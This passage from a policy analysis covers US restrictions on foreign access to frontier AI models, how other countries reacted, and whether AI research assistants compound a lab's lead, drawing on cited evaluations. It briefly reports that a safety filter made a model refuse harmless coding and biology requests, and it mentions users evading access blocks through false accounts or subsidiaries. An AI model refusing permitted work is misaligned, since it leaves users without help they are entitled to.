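The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such a rule shuts most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because many of these staff have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order exempted. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access to Mythos after only two weeks. If the model made an engineer 20% more productive, the engineer would lose less than two days' work over ten working days without it.

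A permanent rule would be much more serious. It would divide a laboratory's researchers into those with access and those without, and give those without it a reason to work in London or Beijing. The two-week cutoff was too short to show whether they would leave.

The order continued to affect customers after it was lifted. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter it had added to get the order lifted also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some users complained within days that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic questions in biology, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. A Commerce Department spokesman said that the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", Fortune (2026) reported.

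Foreign governments and companies mostly reacted with statements. The founder of Upstage, a South Korean AI company, called for his country to be as self-reliant as possible. The European Union stressed "digital sovereignty", meaning control over its own technology. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, told a panel that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

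Other reactions went the opposite way. Gordon reports that Japan, which had been using Mythos to look for security flaws, suggested it might turn to OpenAI. In that case, the United States would have kept the customer. The State Department announced that 35 countries had signed its declaration on AI, part of an effort to build a supply chain around American technology. An Emirati minister said it was "too early to tell" what the order would mean.

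A government can sign a declaration or praise sovereignty without changing what it buys. Contracts would be better evidence, because they would show whether a ministry that was about to buy Claude bought something else or added a second supplier. Paul Triolo expected companies and governments to look at Chinese models as well as alternatives such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. If some of them chose Mistral or Cohere, that part of the business the United States lost went to friendly countries and did not help China.

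Several governments also restrict Chinese AI, which limits what China can gain from American mistakes. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic restricted them in its state administration that July. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also often need a supplier bound by contract, which they don't get by just downloading a model.

### If China restricted its models

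Z.ai had promised models that no government could withdraw, but that promise was soon in doubt. In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to models from three companies, including Z.ai.

China would have more to lose from such limits than its developers' revenue suggests. Foreign companies choose its models because they are cheap and because nobody can take them away. If China banned new open releases, its models would stay cheap for a while, but foreign companies could no longer count on continued access. Existing copies would keep working, but as Sequoia Capital points out, companies that build on them count on regular upgrades and would fall behind without them. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so customers would notice the missing upgrades within a year.

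American developers would also lose something, since companies such as Thinking Machines and the maker of Cursor have built on Kimi. They could switch to open models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and those companies would gain the users that Alibaba and Moonshot lost. China's draft controls of October 2026 avoid most of this damage by not restricting published models.

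## Frontier models as tools for AI research

Most of the people who lost access in these cut-offs were using AI to write software or text. An AI developer that loses a model also loses a research tool, because developers now use their best models to write code, choose experiments and run them. If a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, and the next one helps even more, a rival with weaker models could fall further behind with every generation. The gap equation leaves out this effect because it treats each side's own research speed as fixed.

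### How a lead could compound

Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months of research without AI assistants. A leader whose assistants double its speed needs 6 months per generation, and a rival whose assistants make it 1.5 times as fast needs 8. If the two start level, the rival falls two months further behind with each generation and finishes the fourth eight months after the leader.

This assumes that neither side's assistants improve. If each new model is a better assistant than the last, the rival gets the same boost once it reaches the same generation. In the table, the first assistants make research 1.5 times as fast, and the next three generations make it 2, 3 and 4 times as fast. The rival starts six months after the leader.

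| Generation | Leader finishes | Rival finishes, using only its own models | Rival finishes, using the leader's models on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 8 | Month 14 | Month 12.5 |
| 2 | Month 14 | Month 20 | Month 17 |
| 3 | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 20.3 |

A rival confined to its own models stays exactly six months behind, because it repeats the leader's steps at the leader's speed. But the gap between their models grows from 0.75 of a generation when the rival starts to 1.3 in month 18, because progress speeds up. A rival that can use the leader's models keeps the gap at 0.75 of a generation and cuts its lag to just over two months.

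In this example, withholding models therefore preserves the rival's lag but doesn't lengthen it. The lag would grow only if the rival had a lasting handicap, such as too few chips to run its assistants and experiments.

### What developers and testers have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models.

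OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better delegation could explain part of the rise. The success rate also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, because people have to find and redo the failures. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

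*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that judgement, the ability to choose experiments and interpret their results, on eight research problems. The model under test described experiments, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran them on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions. The best human attempt at each problem was the benchmark, and a model that matched it in half the chip time scored 2.

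Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while Opus 4.8 scored 0.84. The best models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the quality of the final results, regardless of chip time, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate.

TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem to work on, and its problems have quick, reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' scores roughly halved, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified and none of the experts' submissions contained a newly invented component, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

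MiniMax has stated that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. The statement does not show how much time this saved, but it suggests that Chinese developers can get some of this help from their own models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has produced the closest thing to a measurement of overall speed. It found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Full automation looks further off. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a new evaluation by Epoch AI.

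### How much a rival loses by using an older model

Unlike these figures, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares people using a frontier model with people using an older one, as a Chinese developer cut off from Claude would have to. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which is about four months older, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

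That is a large difference for four months of progress, but it comes from a pilot study of one task with an easily measured result. If tasks like it made up half of a developer's work and the other half went no faster, the work overall would go about 1.3 times as fast. This is close to the difference between the two sides in the first example above, where the rival lost two months per generation.

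The TasteVal trends imply that the loss from using an older assistant could range from small to very large, depending on the measure. Chinese models have usually taken 6.5 months to match an American record. If scores double every three months, an assistant 6.5 months behind would need about 4.5 times as much chip time to reach the same result as the newer one. Judged by final results alone, the newer assistant would be only about 1.4 times as good.

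The higher figure overstates the loss, because a developer whose model is worse than its researchers at choosing experiments can let the researchers choose. It then trails by the frontier model's margin over those researchers, which is 2.3 for Opus 5.5. Even that is probably too high for a real laboratory, since Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

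A follower can also make a weaker model think for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its score rose by 38%, equivalent to 1.4 months of progress, and the total cost rose by 53%. The gain could be due to chance, and the extra thinking uses chips, which Chinese companies are short of.

For some research work, using an older model may be no disadvantage. scaling01 placed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, level with Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that determines how efficiently a chip runs a model. Researchers need new kernels to test new designs quickly. But the frontier has advanced a lot since July, and testers may struggle to track the gap between older and newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are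 also getting harder to measure.

### Why chips may matter more than the assistant

Better judgement makes each experiment more useful, but a developer still needs chips to run the experiments. In TasteVal's terms, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and an assistant that scores 2.3 would have less than a quarter of the experimental capacity the leader would have with no assistant.

OpenAI's researchers put a lower value on their assistants. In a hypothetical trade, the median of 101 respondents would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep frontier coding agents. Being willing to give up 30% of the compute implies that the agents are worth about as much as a 1.4-fold increase in compute, or less than two months of progress at the 14-fold annual growth in effective compute used earlier. These answers are opinions, but the respondents use the agents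 every day.

Assistants also need chips to run. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, at least three times what Epoch AI estimates a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns in a year. A company short of chips or money could not use assistants on that scale even if it had the same model. In April 2026, Epoch AI called AI-assisted research a "wildcard" because frontier companies can run more copies of better models, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap did not. Epoch AI thought the gains at the time were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

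A laboratory that can't freely use its newest model may shift computing capacity to experiments on other models. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules in August confined Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This doesn't show that the replacement experiments were as valuable. The episode also concerns experiments on Astra rather than its use as a research assistant.

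Economists have modelled when AI could keep speeding up research without more chips. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, summarised by Jaffe and Sherburn, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise effective research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 9%, excluding any improvement in the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that including this improvement could make progress self-sustaining, but mainly if AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining only under more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. An early lead in AI assistants should therefore help a laboratory that still depends on people and chips, but should not make its progress self-sustaining.

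### Unreleased models and released ones

Keeping a model inside the laboratory should protect a lead better than releasing it and blocking foreign users. A rival can't query an unreleased model through a false account, distil it or reach it through a subsidiary in Singapore, while the leader's own researchers can still use it. Some users have got around blocks on released models, and customers who comply can often switch to another model that is nearly as good.

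The advantage lasts only as long as the leader withholds the model. At the three-month doubling rate, the six weeks that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement gave them a 1.4-fold advantage in choosing experiments. A leader that never released its best model could extend that advantage to the full gap between its models and the rival's, but it would lose the sales that pay for chips, and another American company might release something similar anyway.

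Government policy can unintentionally lengthen the period of private use. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the law on releases was unclear. Other rules, such as the June order and the August framework, deny some of the leader's own staff access to the models. Delaying a release protects a research lead only if the laboratory can keep using the model before then.

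### Whether this strengthens the case for restriction

Anthropic thinks restricting access slows a rival's AI progress. It says that Chinese laboratories both distill American models and use them as tools for their own AI research, and in its pessimistic scenario for 2028 this access helps them approach parity. It also expects the leader's advantage to grow as models do more of the research. If so, delaying a rival now matters more than delaying it by the same amount later. The same reasoning would support CNAS's argument that Washington should act on distillation before anyone has measured its effect, because waiting is more harmful when leads compound.

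Yet the compounding that Anthropic describes starts with chips. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and models that do research speed up this cycle. This is a better argument for chip controls than for blocking Chinese users of Claude.

The argument against restricting access is that withholding a model achieves little while nearly equal ones are free to download. This argument was strongest in July 2026, when K3 was about five months behind the frontier but matched it on kernels. It has weakened since, because the best American models have pulled further ahead. If Chinese models keep falling behind, blocking access to released American models will hinder Chinese researchers more and give them more reason to evade the blocks.

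Publishing a single model could also undo many access restrictions at once. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which is about whether governments could still restrain dangerous AI rather than who leads, warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms just by running. If a developer published such a model's weights, a rival's progress would depend mainly on how many chips it had.
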